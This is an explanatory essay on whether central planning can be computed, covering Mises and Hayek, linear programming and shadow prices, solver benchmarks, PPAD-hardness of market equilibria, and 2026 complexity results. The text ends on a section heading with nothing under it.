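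Kirzner also sees a single position that became clearer over time. He distinguishes three things an economist can understand about prices: they reflect scarcity, they communicate information about it, and they alert people to opportunities nobody has noticed yet. On his account, Mises wrote mainly about scarcity in 1920 because his opponents had not understood even that, while Hayek emphasised communication in 1945.

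Murphy thinks Mises and Hayek made different arguments, because Mises, as Salerno also stresses, granted his planner all the relevant technical knowledge. Such a planner still could not tell, even afterwards, whether the resources had gone to their best uses. Murphy therefore accepts Lange's point that Hayek conceded something Mises never would have.

The case of a fully informed planner supports Murphy. Hayek said a single mind with all the data could solve the problem by giving each scarce resource a number that reflects its importance, then adjusting quantities a little at a time. He agreed with Mises that nobody can run a complicated economy without some common measure. Mises thought this measure had to come from exchange between owners, though, and Hayek did not. The difference is smaller if Mises granted planners only technical knowledge, because Hayek's planner also starts with a complete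 set of preferences. But Mises had said that planners might know exactly which goods people needed most urgently.

Some of their followers combine the two arguments. In a foreword to Lavoie's *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985), Boettke and the economist Virgil Storr write that competition generates the knowledge people need to decide which plans to pursue. On this view, the prices Mises wanted are part of the knowledge Hayek thought planners would lack. Nobody could then be fully informed without a market, so the disagreement about a fully informed planner disappears. But the combined argument has to show that planners could not produce an adequate substitute for those prices, and Mises had argued for that only by rejecting the substitutes he knew of.

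## How long would it take to compute a plan?

Mises rejected several substitutes for market prices in 1920, before linear programming existed. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed it in the late 1930s, after a plywood trust asked him how to divide work among its machines. A linear program maximises a weighted sum, such as total output, subject to limits on other weighted sums, such as the amount of each material used. Solving it gives both a plan and a price for every input.

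### Prices without a market

Steele's widgets make a small linear program. Suppose the factory has 90 lb of each material, and let *b* and *c* be the numbers of widgets it makes by method B (5 lb of rubber and 4 lb of wood each) and method C (4 lb and 5 lb). The planners want *b* + *c* to be as large as possible, subject to two limits:

- rubber: 5*b* + 4*c* ≤ 90
- wood: 4*b* + 5*c* ≤ 90

Adding the limits gives 9*b* + 9*c* ≤ 180, so the factory can make at most 20 widgets. Making ten by each method reaches 20 and uses up both stocks exactly, so this is the best plan. With only one method, the factory could make at most 18.

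The shadow price of a resource is the gain from having one more unit of it. Increasing the rubber supply from 90 lb to 91 lb raises the best plan's output from 20 widgets to 20 1/9 (the fraction is a partly finished widget), so a pound of rubber is worth 1/9 of a widget. A pound of wood is worth the same. At these prices, the inputs for method B or C are worth exactly one widget. Method A uses 5 lb of each material to make one widget, but those inputs are worth 10/9 of a widget.

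Shadow prices depend on the stocks. If there were only 60 lb of wood, the best plan would be to make 15 widgets by method B, with 15 lb of rubber left over. An extra pound of rubber would then be worth nothing, and an extra pound of wood would be worth a quarter of a widget.

So a calculation can produce the ratio that Steele's engineer needed, even though nobody has traded any rubber. This is a counterexample to the claim that only exchange between owners can provide a common unit for capital goods. The calculation requires knowing the stocks, the methods and the objective. Mises was willing to assume planners had much of that knowledge, but Hayek was not, and linear programming does not collect it.

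Even correct prices may not be enough to carry out the plan. Since B and C cost the same, a manager who sees only the prices has no reason to prefer either. If every manager picks B, 20 widgets will take 100 lb of rubber, 10 lb more than there is. Lange's board would then raise the price of rubber, everyone would switch to C, and the wood would run out instead. The planners in this example have to tell managers how much to make by each method.

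### A thousand years or twelve seconds

Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long it would take to solve a linear program for the whole Soviet economy. He started from Alec Nove's figure of 12 million distinct products in 1983, which counts each type of ball-bearing and each size of brown shoe separately. Since a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, he multiplied the 12 million products by 1,000 places, a number he considered very conservative, to get 12 billion variables.

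The best methods Shalizi knew of were guaranteed to take a number of steps that grows roughly as the 3.5th power of the number of variables, so a problem a thousand times larger may take about 30 billion times as long. In 2012, commercial software on a desktop computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes. Shalizi generously assumed one second instead. Twelve billion variables would then take 30 billion seconds, or about 1,000 years.

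Accepting errors of one part in a hundred instead of one in a million would not help much, because under the same guarantee it cuts the time by only two thirds. As far as Shalizi knew, computing only the prices and letting firms decide the quantities would not help either, because finding the prices is as hard as finding the plan.

Cockshott and Cottrell (2007), in *Against Hayek*, did a different calculation and got a very different answer. They used an input-output table, which lists what goes into one unit of each product. In their example, a ton of coal takes 0.2 tons of coal and 0.1 tons of iron to produce, and there are similar recipes for iron, corn and bread. Consumers are to receive 20,000 tons of coal and 1,000 tons of bread. The planners proceed as follows:

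1. They add up the direct inputs, which are 2,000 tons of iron, 1,500 tons of corn and another 4,500 tons of coal.
2. Those inputs also take inputs to produce, so the planners repeat the sum with the new totals. The iron they need rises to 2,580 tons.
3. They continue until the totals stop changing. After 20 rounds they have 3,708 tons of iron, 34,896 of coal and 1,667 of corn.

The totals settle because an economy that produces more than it uses up needs smaller additions in each round.

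A full table for 10 million products would have 100 trillion cells, but almost all of them would be zero, because most products aren't used directly in making most others. If each product has 100 direct inputs, only a billion cells are nonzero. Each round takes one multiplication and one addition per nonzero cell, so 12 rounds take about 12 billion of each. A computer that did a billion of each per second would finish in twelve seconds.

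Cockshott and Cottrell were more cautious and allowed 2,000 inputs for each product. They estimated that one processor from 2006 would need about an hour. That looks optimistic, because they had needed 68 seconds on a slightly older machine for a million products with 60 inputs each. At that rate, the full plan would take about six hours, which is still fast enough to compute a new one every day.

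### Why the estimates differ

Cockshott and Cottrell assume one fixed method for each product and work out how much of everything the economy must make, whereas Shalizi's linear program also chooses the methods. If planners wanted 20 widgets and had settled on method B, the balancing procedure would correctly show that they needed 100 lb of rubber and 80 lb of wood, but not that they could make the same 20 widgets from 90 lb of each by mixing B with C. Mises was asking about this kind of choice, so a fast balancing procedure does not answer his objection.

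Cockshott had earlier partly developed a procedure that does. His program in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* starts by dividing the existing machines and materials among industries at random. It finds the input that limits each industry and moves any surplus of the other inputs into a common pool. It then gives resources from the pool to the industries furthest below their targets, takes some back from those furthest above, and repeats. He estimated that planning for a million products would take 10 to 100 billion steps.

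In trials, the program at first settled on plans that left useful stocks unused, so he added random changes to help it escape poor plans. The program keeps within the limits on stocks, which simple balancing does not. But it still assumes that each product is made by one industry using fixed proportions of inputs, and it is not guaranteed to find the best plan.

Shalizi's 1,000 places explain only part of the gap. Adding them to the balancing procedure would multiply the work by 1,000, increasing the time from twelve seconds to a little over three hours. But the planners would already need to have decided which mine supplies which town, and that is also a choice among methods.

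The other large difference is that Shalizi's formula gives an upper bound on how long any problem can take, and most problems take much less. If we read the formula as a literal count of steps, even a problem with 12 million variables would take about 20 million years on a computer that did ten billion steps a second. Yet Shalizi reports that ordinary software solved problems of that size in minutes.

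He acknowledged that economic plans might have a special structure that makes them easier to compute. He considered one such structure, a plan that splits into independent parts, and rejected it because almost everything requires labour. But a plan can be connected and still be sparse, with few inputs for each product. Similarly, a road network can connect every town even though each town has only a few roads.

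Shalizi's estimate is therefore an extrapolation from the methods of 2012. It does not rest on a hardness assumption, and none is available for linear programming, because linear programs can be solved in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). In 2019 computer scientists proved that they can be solved in time that grows at roughly the 2.4th power. With that exponent, the same extrapolation would give about six months.

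### Solvers in 2026

Practical methods have changed more than the guarantees. *D-PDLP* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two older families of methods struggle with very large problems. The simplex method can take exponential time in the worst case, and interior-point methods depend on a step that is hard to divide among many processors. Newer solvers use much simpler steps that suit graphics processors (GPUs), which do many small calculations at once.

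These solvers keep a trial plan and a trial set of prices. In each round, they expand activities whose output is worth more than their inputs at the current prices and shrink the others. They then raise the price of any input the plan overuses and lower the price of any input it leaves idle. This is close to what Lange wanted his board to do, except that no real goods have to move between rounds. Lange's scheme can also circle around the answer instead of settling on it. The solvers avoid this by basing each price change on how the plan is changing as well as on its current state.

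Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, used this approach to solve a problem with 13.6 billion variables, more than Shalizi's 12 billion, in 32 minutes. Their other results show why nobody should conclude that a national plan would also take half an hour:

| Problem | Variables | Limits | GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shipment problem | 13.6 billion | 2 million | 76 | 32 minutes |
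| Smaller artificial shipment problem | 8 billion | 101 million | 12 | 4.1 hours |
| World shipping | 229 million | 15 million | 2 | 32 minutes |
| Fitting a classifier to public data | 259 million | 150 million | 8 | 10.4 hours |
| Heat source, easy version | 32 million | 16 million | 8 | 8 hours |
| Heat source, hard version | 32 million | 16 million | – | not solved |

The number of variables is a poor predictor of solving time. The two heat-source problems are the same size, but the solver finished only one of them. The solving times also exclude data preparation.

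The record problem is simpler than planning an economy in two ways. It has only 2 million limits, whereas a plan needs one for each product in each place to keep total use within supply. Each variable in the record problem also appears in only about three limits, while a product may have a hundred inputs. With 12 billion variables and 100 inputs each, a plan would have about 1.2 trillion non-zero entries, some 30 times as many as the record problem. That is a modest gap by the standards of computing, but the number of rounds the solver would need is unknown and can't be determined from the problem's size.

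Planners could also save time by starting from yesterday's plan or by grouping similar products. The evidence no longer supports an estimate of 1,000 years, but it doesn't yet show that anyone could optimise a whole economy overnight.

### Engelhardt's computation problem

The largest estimate in this literature comes from Lucas Engelhardt, an economist in the Austrian tradition. His *Central Planning's Computation Problem* (2013) added a third objection to those of Mises and Hayek, which he thought would stop planners even if the other two did not. He left out production. His planners only have to divide a fixed stock of 80,000 kinds of consumer goods among 6 billion people, and they already know how much satisfaction each person would get from each good, measured on a common scale.

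That makes 480 trillion quantities to find. Engelhardt used one equation for each and assumed that the planners would solve them by Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school of removing one unknown at a time. The number of steps grows as the cube of the number of equations. He calculated that the 500 fastest supercomputers of 2013, working together, would take 10.5 quintillion years.

In *Critique of Engelhardt on planning* (2021), Allin Cottrell answered that Gaussian elimination was the wrong algorithm. It cannot solve the problem as stated, because it may give somebody a negative number of shoes. Cottrell's own method starts with equal shares and moves each good towards the people who value an extra unit more.

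For example, suppose Ann values her next orange at 10 minus the number she has, and Ben values his at 6 minus the number he has. If each starts with five, the next orange is worth 5 to Ann and 1 to Ben. Moving two of Ben's oranges to Ann makes both values 3, and no further move can raise the total value. A desktop computer solved this kind of problem for 10,000 people and 10,000 goods in about a minute, and Cottrell estimated that a supercomputer could solve Engelhardt's largest case in about five minutes.

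But Cottrell had made the problem easier by treating each good separately. Engelhardt had allowed the value of one good to depend on another, as the value of a baseball bat depends on having a ball. Cwik and Engelhardt (2023), in *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, accepted the criticism of Gaussian elimination, put these interactions back and enlarged the problem. They assumed 8.2 billion users, including firms, and 373 million goods, the number on sale at Amazon. With a faster supercomputer, their answer was 108,529 years. (They also reworked the original case, with 80,000 goods, and got eight minutes. The figures in their appendix actually give about six days, because of an arithmetic slip.)

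The new estimate depends on the implausible assumption that every good interacts with every other good for every user. A person's valuation of a toothbrush would have to depend separately on each of 373 million other items. Under this assumption, no algorithm could make the problem manageable, because the fastest computer would need decades just to read the data once. If each good interacted with only 100 others, the same calculation would take about eleven days.

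Few defenders of planning want to solve this problem. Lange would have let consumers buy what they liked, and so would Cockshott and Cottrell. Cwik and Engelhardt reply that using a market for consumer goods means abandoning central planning. That is partly a dispute about what "central planning" means, since the planners in these schemes would still decide how to produce everything. Cottrell adds that markets don't solve the problem either. They let people make trades that benefit both sides, which isn't the same as maximising total satisfaction.

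Engelhardt's 2013 argument clearly depends on an unproved belief about computation. He concluded that the task was beyond any computer "even in theory", but he had considered only one algorithm. The 2023 paper is more careful and allows that better algorithms may appear. Engelhardt also distinguished his objection from those of Mises and Hayek, so its failure does not weaken theirs.

### Fixed costs

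Linear programming assumes that doing twice as much takes twice the inputs. Shalizi's counterexample is a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which needs a crew and most of its fuel however few passengers it carries. If each flight has 100 seats and costs 60, and 110 people want to travel, the linear program schedules 1.1 flights at a cost of 66. The planners must either run two flights for 120 or leave ten people behind.

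Choices like this are non-convex, meaning a mixture of two workable plans may not be workable. Planners can run one flight or two, but not one and a half. No known algorithm solves every such problem quickly, and trying every combination soon becomes hopeless, as with the hundred competing projects. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* lets a factory's needs vary with its output by having managers report how much milk they need for one pound of cheese, then two, then three. But its method is guaranteed to find the best plan only if the problem remains convex.

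This limits planning by computer, though less so when the numbers are large. If 11,050 people want to travel, the linear program schedules 110.5 flights, and rounding up to 111 raises the cost by less than half a per cent. Planners can also use the linear program to work out the most they could still save, because no real timetable can cost less than the fractional one. Rounding works less well for one-off decisions, such as whether to build a railway, or for industries where costs keep falling as output grows.

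Fixed costs cause trouble for markets too. Shalizi notes that they undermine the theorems about the efficiency of competitive markets and help large firms become monopolies.

### What should the plan maximise?

The widget factory had an obvious objective because it made only one product. Suppose a pound of wood can also make a stool, and a pound of rubber a pair of boots. If the planners value a stool or a pair of boots at a tenth of a widget, the best plan is still 20 widgets and nothing else. If they value each at an eighth, the best plan is 90 stools, 90 pairs of boots and no widgets. The computation is correct both times, but a small change in the values reverses the plan.

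Kantorovich avoided choosing weights by fixing the proportions of the final goods and maximising the number of complete sets. With one stool and one pair of boots for each widget, the factory could make about 16 sets. Shalizi objects that somebody still has to choose the proportions. Planners cannot simply maximise profit either, because they set the prices that determine what is profitable.

Voting would help with large choices, such as how much to spend on hospitals. But no voter could compare two plans that each list billions of quantities. If people voted on summaries, officials would fill in the details, which Shalizi argues involve value judgments as much as the summaries do.

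Cockshott and Cottrell's partial answer is to set targets for public services politically, price consumer goods by their labour content, and watch what sells. Nobody would then need to write down a weight for every kind of shoe. Shalizi agrees that planners need to know what sells, and credits both Hayek and Lange with seeing this. Sales are a weaker guide to products that don't exist yet, and to how much people should give up now for later output.

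A market sets the weights by what people can pay, so a rich person's whim can count for more than a poor person's need. Shalizi considers this as much a choice of values as any planner's. He is right that neither system gets its objective from mathematics. But Mises argued that planners could not carry out their own objective, whatever it was. If planners have an objective and know their stocks and methods, linear programming is a good answer to him.

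### False reports

A plan computed by linear programming can only be as good as the figures used to compute it. Planners can allow for honest mistakes if the figures are as likely to be too high as too low. Deliberate lies are harder to allow for, and Shalizi knows of "no good mathematical way of dealing with this".

Suppose the manager in charge of method B wants some rubber in reserve and reports needing 6 lb a widget when the true figure is 5. The planners calculate that the best plan makes about 6.4 widgets by method B and 12.9 by method C. Total output falls from 20 to 19.3, and the manager ends up with more than 6 lb of spare rubber. The effect on shadow prices is much larger. Wood now appears to be worth twice as much as rubber, although the two are really worth the same. Anyone who used these prices to design another product would use too much rubber to save wood.

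If the reports are false, a computer with unlimited speed would give the same wrong prices as a slow one. Inspectors could catch some false reports, as auditors do in large companies, but checking every recipe would take many people who know the work.

Planners can avoid collecting every recipe by exchanging messages with firms. In a procedure devised by the French economist Edmond Malinvaud, the centre announces trial prices, firms reply with production proposals, and the centre revises its plan. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, report that under certain assumptions every round produces a workable plan that is at least as good as the last one. The planners could therefore stop when they ran out of time and use the latest plan. But a manager who wants spare rubber can falsify proposals as easily as recipes.

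## Does complexity theory favour markets over planners?

Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so planners who know their stocks, methods and objective face a long but not hopeless calculation. Finding the prices at which a market balances can be a different and harder problem, and some opponents of planning use this as an argument. Moreno-Casas, Espinosa and Wang (2022), in *The political economy of complexity*, argue that planning fails partly because nobody can compute an economy's equilibrium, and they cite work describing the calculation of equilibrium prices as NP-hard. Hayek would have called this problem "purely one of logic". Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, disputes the attitude behind that phrase, that once we know something can be computed, the time it takes is only a practical matter.

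### P, NP and PPAD

P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Finding the cheapest of a hundred quotes is in P, and so is linear programming.

NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. Suppose a ministry must spend exactly 100 on projects that cost 13, 22, 29, 35, 41 and 58. Anyone can check that 13, 29 and 58 add up to 100. Finding those three takes some trial and error, and with other costs there might be no such set. Computer scientists call this problem Subset Sum.

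Every problem in P is also in NP, but whether the two classes are the same is the most famous open question in computer science. *P vs. NP for Dummies*, a post on Aaronson's blog, describes it informally as the question of whether trying the possibilities one by one is ever essentially the best method. Subset Sum is one of the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in the class. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as Subset Sum.

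PPAD contains problems whose solution certainly exists but may be hard to find. The standard example is End-of-Line. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (Liu, 2026) describes it as being given one end of a line and having to find another. Imagine a building with 2¹⁰⁰ rooms. Two short rules tell you, for any room, which room comes next and which came before. No room has more than one entrance or more than one exit, and the room where you start has an exit but no entrance. As you walk, you can never return to a room you have visited, because it would need an extra entrance. The building is finite, so you must eventually reach a room with no exit. But the walk could take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

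The usual proofs that a general equilibrium exists rely on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, and one way to prove that theorem is to follow a path like this to its end. That is why equilibrium problems turn up in PPAD. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in PPAD.

Such problems are probably not NP-hard, because computer scientists have good theoretical reasons to doubt that finding a solution that is guaranteed to exist can be as hard as Subset Sum. If P equals NP, every problem in PPAD is easy, but PPAD could be easy even if P and NP differ. So anyone who says that equilibrium prices are too hard to compute is assuming something stronger than P ≠ NP, which is itself unproved.

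### Which markets are hard?

Whether complexity theory favours markets over planners depends on what people want and where their incomes come from. In the simplest model, wants are linear, so a person values the tenth loaf as much as the first. Polynomial-time algorithms for finding equilibrium prices in such markets have existed since the early 2000s. They also exist for markets in which a rise in the price of one good never reduces the demand for another.

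In 2009 Xi Chen, Decheng Dai, Ye Du and Shang-Hua Teng studied a slightly more realistic model of wants, in which a person might value each of the first three loaves at 5 and any further loaf at 2. Even this limited form of diminishing marginal utility makes finding an equilibrium PPAD-complete, at least when people's incomes come from selling what they own. Vijay Vazirani and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 2011 that the problem is no easier when people have fixed money incomes.

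Incomes do matter in Leontief economies, where people want goods in fixed proportions, such as one cup of coffee with one spoon of sugar.

| What people want | Where incomes come from | Finding an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Fixed sums or sales of their own goods | Polynomial time |
| Fixed proportions | Fixed sums | Polynomial time, to any chosen accuracy |
| Fixed proportions | Sales of their own goods | PPAD-hard |
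| Value falls in steps | Fixed sums or sales of their own goods | PPAD-complete |

In 1960 the American economist Herbert Scarf published an example that illustrates the trouble in Leontief economies. Three people each own one unit of a good and want to consume it in equal amounts with one other good. Ann owns bread and also wants cheese, Ben owns cheese and also wants wine, and Cora owns wine and also wants bread. If all three prices are equal, supply equals demand in every market.

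Now suppose bread costs 2 and cheese and wine each cost 1. Ann's income is 2, so she can buy two thirds of a unit each of bread and cheese. Ben can buy half a unit of each good he wants, and Cora can buy a third. Together they want one unit of bread, so the bread market balances although its price is twice as high as it should be. There is too little cheese and too much wine. A planning board that followed Lange's rule would leave the price of bread alone, raise the price of cheese and cut the price of wine. Scarf proved that if prices keep adjusting smoothly in this way, they circle the equilibrium without ever reaching it.

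This example shows that a market or a board can miss an equilibrium that is easy to calculate. PPAD-hardness is a claim about calculation. It means that no polynomial-time algorithm finds an equilibrium in every market of the given kind, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, which nobody has ruled out.

The claim also concerns worst cases. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, showed that small random changes to the numbers do not eliminate the hard cases. But they added that this does not necessarily make game and market problems hard in practice.

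### The parity objection

The computer scientist Kamal Jain summed up an awkward consequence of these results: "If your laptop cannot find it, neither can the market." The argument behind the remark goes like this:

1. Suppose no algorithm finds equilibria in polynomial time for every market of some kind.
2. A computer can imitate a market of people and machines without taking enormously longer than the market does.
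3. If every such market settled at an equilibrium within a polynomial number of trades, a programmer could therefore find equilibria in polynomial time by imitating the traders.
4. So some of these markets do not settle quickly either.

A hardness result therefore can't show by itself that markets do something planners cannot. If it is true, it limits both.

Step 2 is an assumption too. Most computer scientists would accept it, perhaps with an allowance for quantum computers, but nobody has proved it. A follower of Hayek might doubt it on the grounds that no computer can imitate tacit skill, but that gives no reason to think that skilled traders solve PPAD-complete problems.

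The programmer would also need to know what every trader wants and can do. Parity assumes that both methods compute from the same facts, so it doesn't refute Hayek's argument that planners lack those facts.

### Does a market have to reach equilibrium?

An obvious reply is that defenders of markets never claimed that markets would reach equilibrium. Moreno-Casas and colleagues themselves describe the economy as a system that keeps changing and is unlikely to be near any overall optimum. Mises and Hayek said similar things.

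This answers the parity objection to markets, but it also gives up the argument against planners. If people can live well in an economy that is only roughly in balance, planners don't need an exact equilibrium either. Moreno-Casas and colleagues also argue that planned economies adapt less well. That may be true, but the difficulty of computing an equilibrium is no evidence for it.

Even a rough balance is not always easy to find. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, studied a problem that researchers often use to prove other equilibrium problems hard. The task is to find values between 0 and 1 for many quantities, each of which must follow from others by a simple rule, such as being their sum. An algorithm can do this in polynomial time if every rule may be off by a sixth, but the problem is PPAD-complete for any fixed error smaller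 than that.

A related conjecture holds that the problem stays hard even if a small share of the rules can fail completely. A manuscript by an OpenAI model, listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), reports a proof of it. As Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos note, earlier work had applied this conjecture to markets. If it is true, then for some small fixed margin of error it is PPAD-hard to find prices at which every buyer gets nearly the best they can afford and demand nearly matches supply. Markets would then escape the objection only if "near enough" allowed a larger error than that.

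Planners can sometimes avoid the hard computation. Suppose people's values fall in steps, as with the loaves, and the planners know those values and decide how much weight to give each person. They can then find the allocation with the greatest weighted total by solving a linear program. No change to that allocation can make one person better off without making another worse off, and its shadow prices would support it as a market equilibrium if people had the right incomes. The computation the planners avoid, which is PPAD-complete, is finding the weights at which each person's share costs exactly what that person has to spend.

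Planners who are free to set the distribution of income can skip that step, but a market cannot, because what people own determines what they can buy. On this narrow point complexity theory slightly favours planners, provided they have the facts and somebody has settled the weights. Lange's planners would lose most of this advantage, because they let people spend given incomes as they liked. When fixed costs make the problem non-convex, planners face problems as hard as Subset Sum, though markets have no general method for solving those either.

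### Many minds at once

A market has billions of people thinking at the same time, but this gives it little advantage over a planner on problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. Trying every selection from a hundred projects would take one computer 40 trillion years and eight billion computers 5,000 years. If the list grew to 133 projects, the eight billion computers would also need about 40 trillion years.

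Planners can use many processors too. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, Shalizi imagines planners who cut an unmanageable problem into pieces, give each piece to a processor and ignore most of the connections between them. Each processor would be very much like a firm, and its size would depend on how much information it could handle. The mismatches between processors would resemble what Marxists call the anarchy of the market. Letting the processors respond to prices would remove the worst mismatches.

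Shalizi notes that the state or the workers could own these units. So the need to divide up the work is a good argument against one office deciding everything, but it doesn't settle who should own the factories. Mises would say that prices between commonly owned units are not real prices, but that is an argument about ownership, not running time.

### Axtell's traders

The best evidence that markets might compute something quickly is a 2005 model by Robert Axtell, who simulates economies. The model has no single price list for everybody. People meet in pairs or small groups, trade whenever all would gain, and stop when no such trade is left. Shalizi reports that this process gets close to a set of equilibrium prices in a time that grows roughly as the square of the problem's size, much faster than any centralised method he knew of.

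But the outcome is path-dependent, meaning it depends on who happened to meet whom. Suppose Cora has a boat that is worth 10 to her, 50 to Ann and 60 to Ben. If Cora meets Ann first, she might sell it to her for 30, and Ann might then sell it to Ben for 55. If Cora meets Ben first, she might sell it to him for 35. Ben ends up with the boat both times, and no further trade would benefit both sides, but in the first case Ann has made 25. With a single price for everyone, the boat would have cost between 50 and 60, Ann would have made nothing and Cora would have been richer.

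This explains how Axtell's traders can be fast even if PPAD is hard. They find some allocation that leaves no further gains from trade, which is easier than finding the one that a single set of prices would produce from what people owned at the start. The centralised methods were slower partly because they were solving a different problem. The model is appealing as a description of real markets, since real people do buy at different prices and keep the profits. But anyone who relies on it has to give up the claim that markets give everybody what they would get at equilibrium prices.

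Nothing in the mathematics prevents a planner from running the same procedure. Cottrell's program already did something similar without payments, by moving oranges from people who valued another one less to people who valued it more. A planner with a computer could also run the meetings in many different orders and choose the result with the fairest distribution, while real traders meet in only one order.

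The planner would have to know what the boat was worth to everyone, though, whereas Cora needs to know only what it is worth to her and what Ann is offering. If the planner asked people to trade among themselves, it would not need a central list of values, but then, as Shalizi says of Axtell's model, the economy would be a market one, not a planned one. The model also covers only exchange. To apply it to blast furnaces, someone would have to decide who trades them and what those people stand to gain, which brings back Mises's dispute with Polányi.

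### How safe are the assumptions?

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) and a stronger version of it were refuted in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), one of the company's internal models found the core of its refutation on 16 October, with no human input. OpenAI's model had independently found a similar result, and both have been checked in Lean. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation followed within about a month.

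The gain in speed is tiny. Trying every setting of *n* switches takes 2 to the power *n* steps. OpenAI's algorithm multiplies that exponent by a factor that shrinks like log log *n* divided by the square root of log *n*. If we ignore constants and use base-2 logarithms, the factor is still 1 for 65,536 switches, so it saves nothing, and it falls to 0.13 only when *n* has about 3,000 digits. According to Szeider, the algorithm tries every combination until there are 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and conditions.

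Lance Fortnow, who co-writes *Computational Complexity*, stresses that the algorithm doesn't extend to everything in NP. It gives nothing new for Subset Sum or the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of *n* towns), because rewriting them as 3-SAT puzzles adds so many switches that the saving disappears. A separate result in the *OpenAI Math Collection* lowers the number of steps for Subset Sum from roughly 2 to the power 0.5*n* to 2 to the power 0.49*n*, which halves the work for a hundred projects.

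Fortnow also points out that the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false. If someone proved that a scheduling problem was hard by assuming the hypothesis, the problem may still be hard, but that argument no longer establishes it.

Two other assumptions were refuted in the same month. One was about how quickly an algorithm can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other was about how quickly it can find the shortest route between every pair of places on a map, which any transport planner has to do. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published the refutation, and an Anthropic model produced the proof. For the route problem, the running time now grows with the number of places to the power of 2.9995 instead of 3.

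Fortnow's co-author Bill Gasarch had explained about two years earlier why people believed these assumptions, in a note he published unchanged in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed, which he called worth noting but not mathematical evidence. For P and NP, he was more persuaded by the fact that a fast algorithm for one of the hardest problems in NP would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class. The two smaller assumptions had no such support, and each was known to be equivalent to the hardness of only some 15 to 20 problems.

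Not every conjecture of this kind has failed. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports an OpenAI proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that even approximate answers to many problems are hard to find. In the same post, Fortnow added that none of the new results brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP.

The assumption that PPAD is hard seems to fall somewhere between these cases. It has the kind of support that Gasarch valued, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any complete problem in the class would yield one for all the others. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) adds that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms if certain cryptographic assumptions are true. But PPAD is a smaller class than NP, and the cryptographic assumptions are also unproved. The refutations of 2026 do not overturn the assumption that PPAD is hard, because they reduced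 exponents, while refuting this assumption would take a polynomial-time algorithm. The market results of 2009 and 2011 did not rely on the exponential time hypothesis, so they are unaffected.

The worst cases may matter less for practical planning than this suggests. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat the search programs people already use for such puzzles. He adds that, apart from breaking codes, we are running out of real problems that still require P to equal NP.

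### Approximate equilibria after the refutation

Some results about equilibria rely on a hypothesis related to the refuted one. In a game, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount by doing so. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, showed that if End-of-Line takes roughly exponential time, then for some fixed margin of error, finding an approximate equilibrium of a game with *n* strategies per player takes about *n* to the power log *n* steps. With a thousand strategies each, that is around 10³⁰ steps. A known algorithm takes about that many, so the bound is nearly exact.

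Liu used the same assumption to study games like choosing a route to work, where each of *n* commuters cares only about how many others take each road. A polynomial-time algorithm exists if the permitted error is somewhat larger than 1/*n*. With three roads and a permitted error of 1/*n*, no such algorithm exists if the assumption holds.

Rubinstein's bound survives the new 3-SAT algorithms, although it still depends on an unproved assumption. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, say in a footnote that the algorithms do not directly contradict that assumption. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015), in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, had already worded it loosely enough to let the exponent be smaller than *n* by any fixed power of log *n*, and the new algorithms save no more than that.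 Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, states Rubinstein's theorem with an even weaker assumption. That version fails only if someone cuts the exponent for End-of-Line from *n* to something like *n* to the power 0.99, which is a far larger saving than the new algorithms achieve.

A stricter version, which *Smooth Nash Equilibria* uses, requires the exponent to grow in proportion to *n*. No published source seems to settle whether this version is still tenable. The answer probably depends on what *n* counts. If *n* is the number of logic gates needed to write out the two rules of the building, the search for the last room becomes a 3-SAT puzzle of about the same size, and the new algorithms refute the strict version. If *n* is the length of a room number, the rules may be far longer than *n*, and the puzzle may be too large for the new algorithms to help.

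Other limits don't depend on any unproven assumption. Roughgarden mentions proofs that some PPAD problems take exponentially many questions if an algorithm may only ask questions such as which room comes next, without reading the rules. Lange's board would be in a similar position, because it sees how people respond to its prices but not why. In 2010 Christos Papadimitriou and Yannakakis studied procedures that set new prices using only past prices, shortages and surpluses. They proved that no such procedure can bring shortages below a small fraction of supply in every ordinary market within a number of rounds polynomial in the number of goods. The theorem applies to Lange's board and to a market whose traders react only to prices and shortages. It doesn't apply to planners who know the wants and methods behind the demand, or to traders who find out about them in some other way.

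## Can logic or computability theory prove planning impossible?

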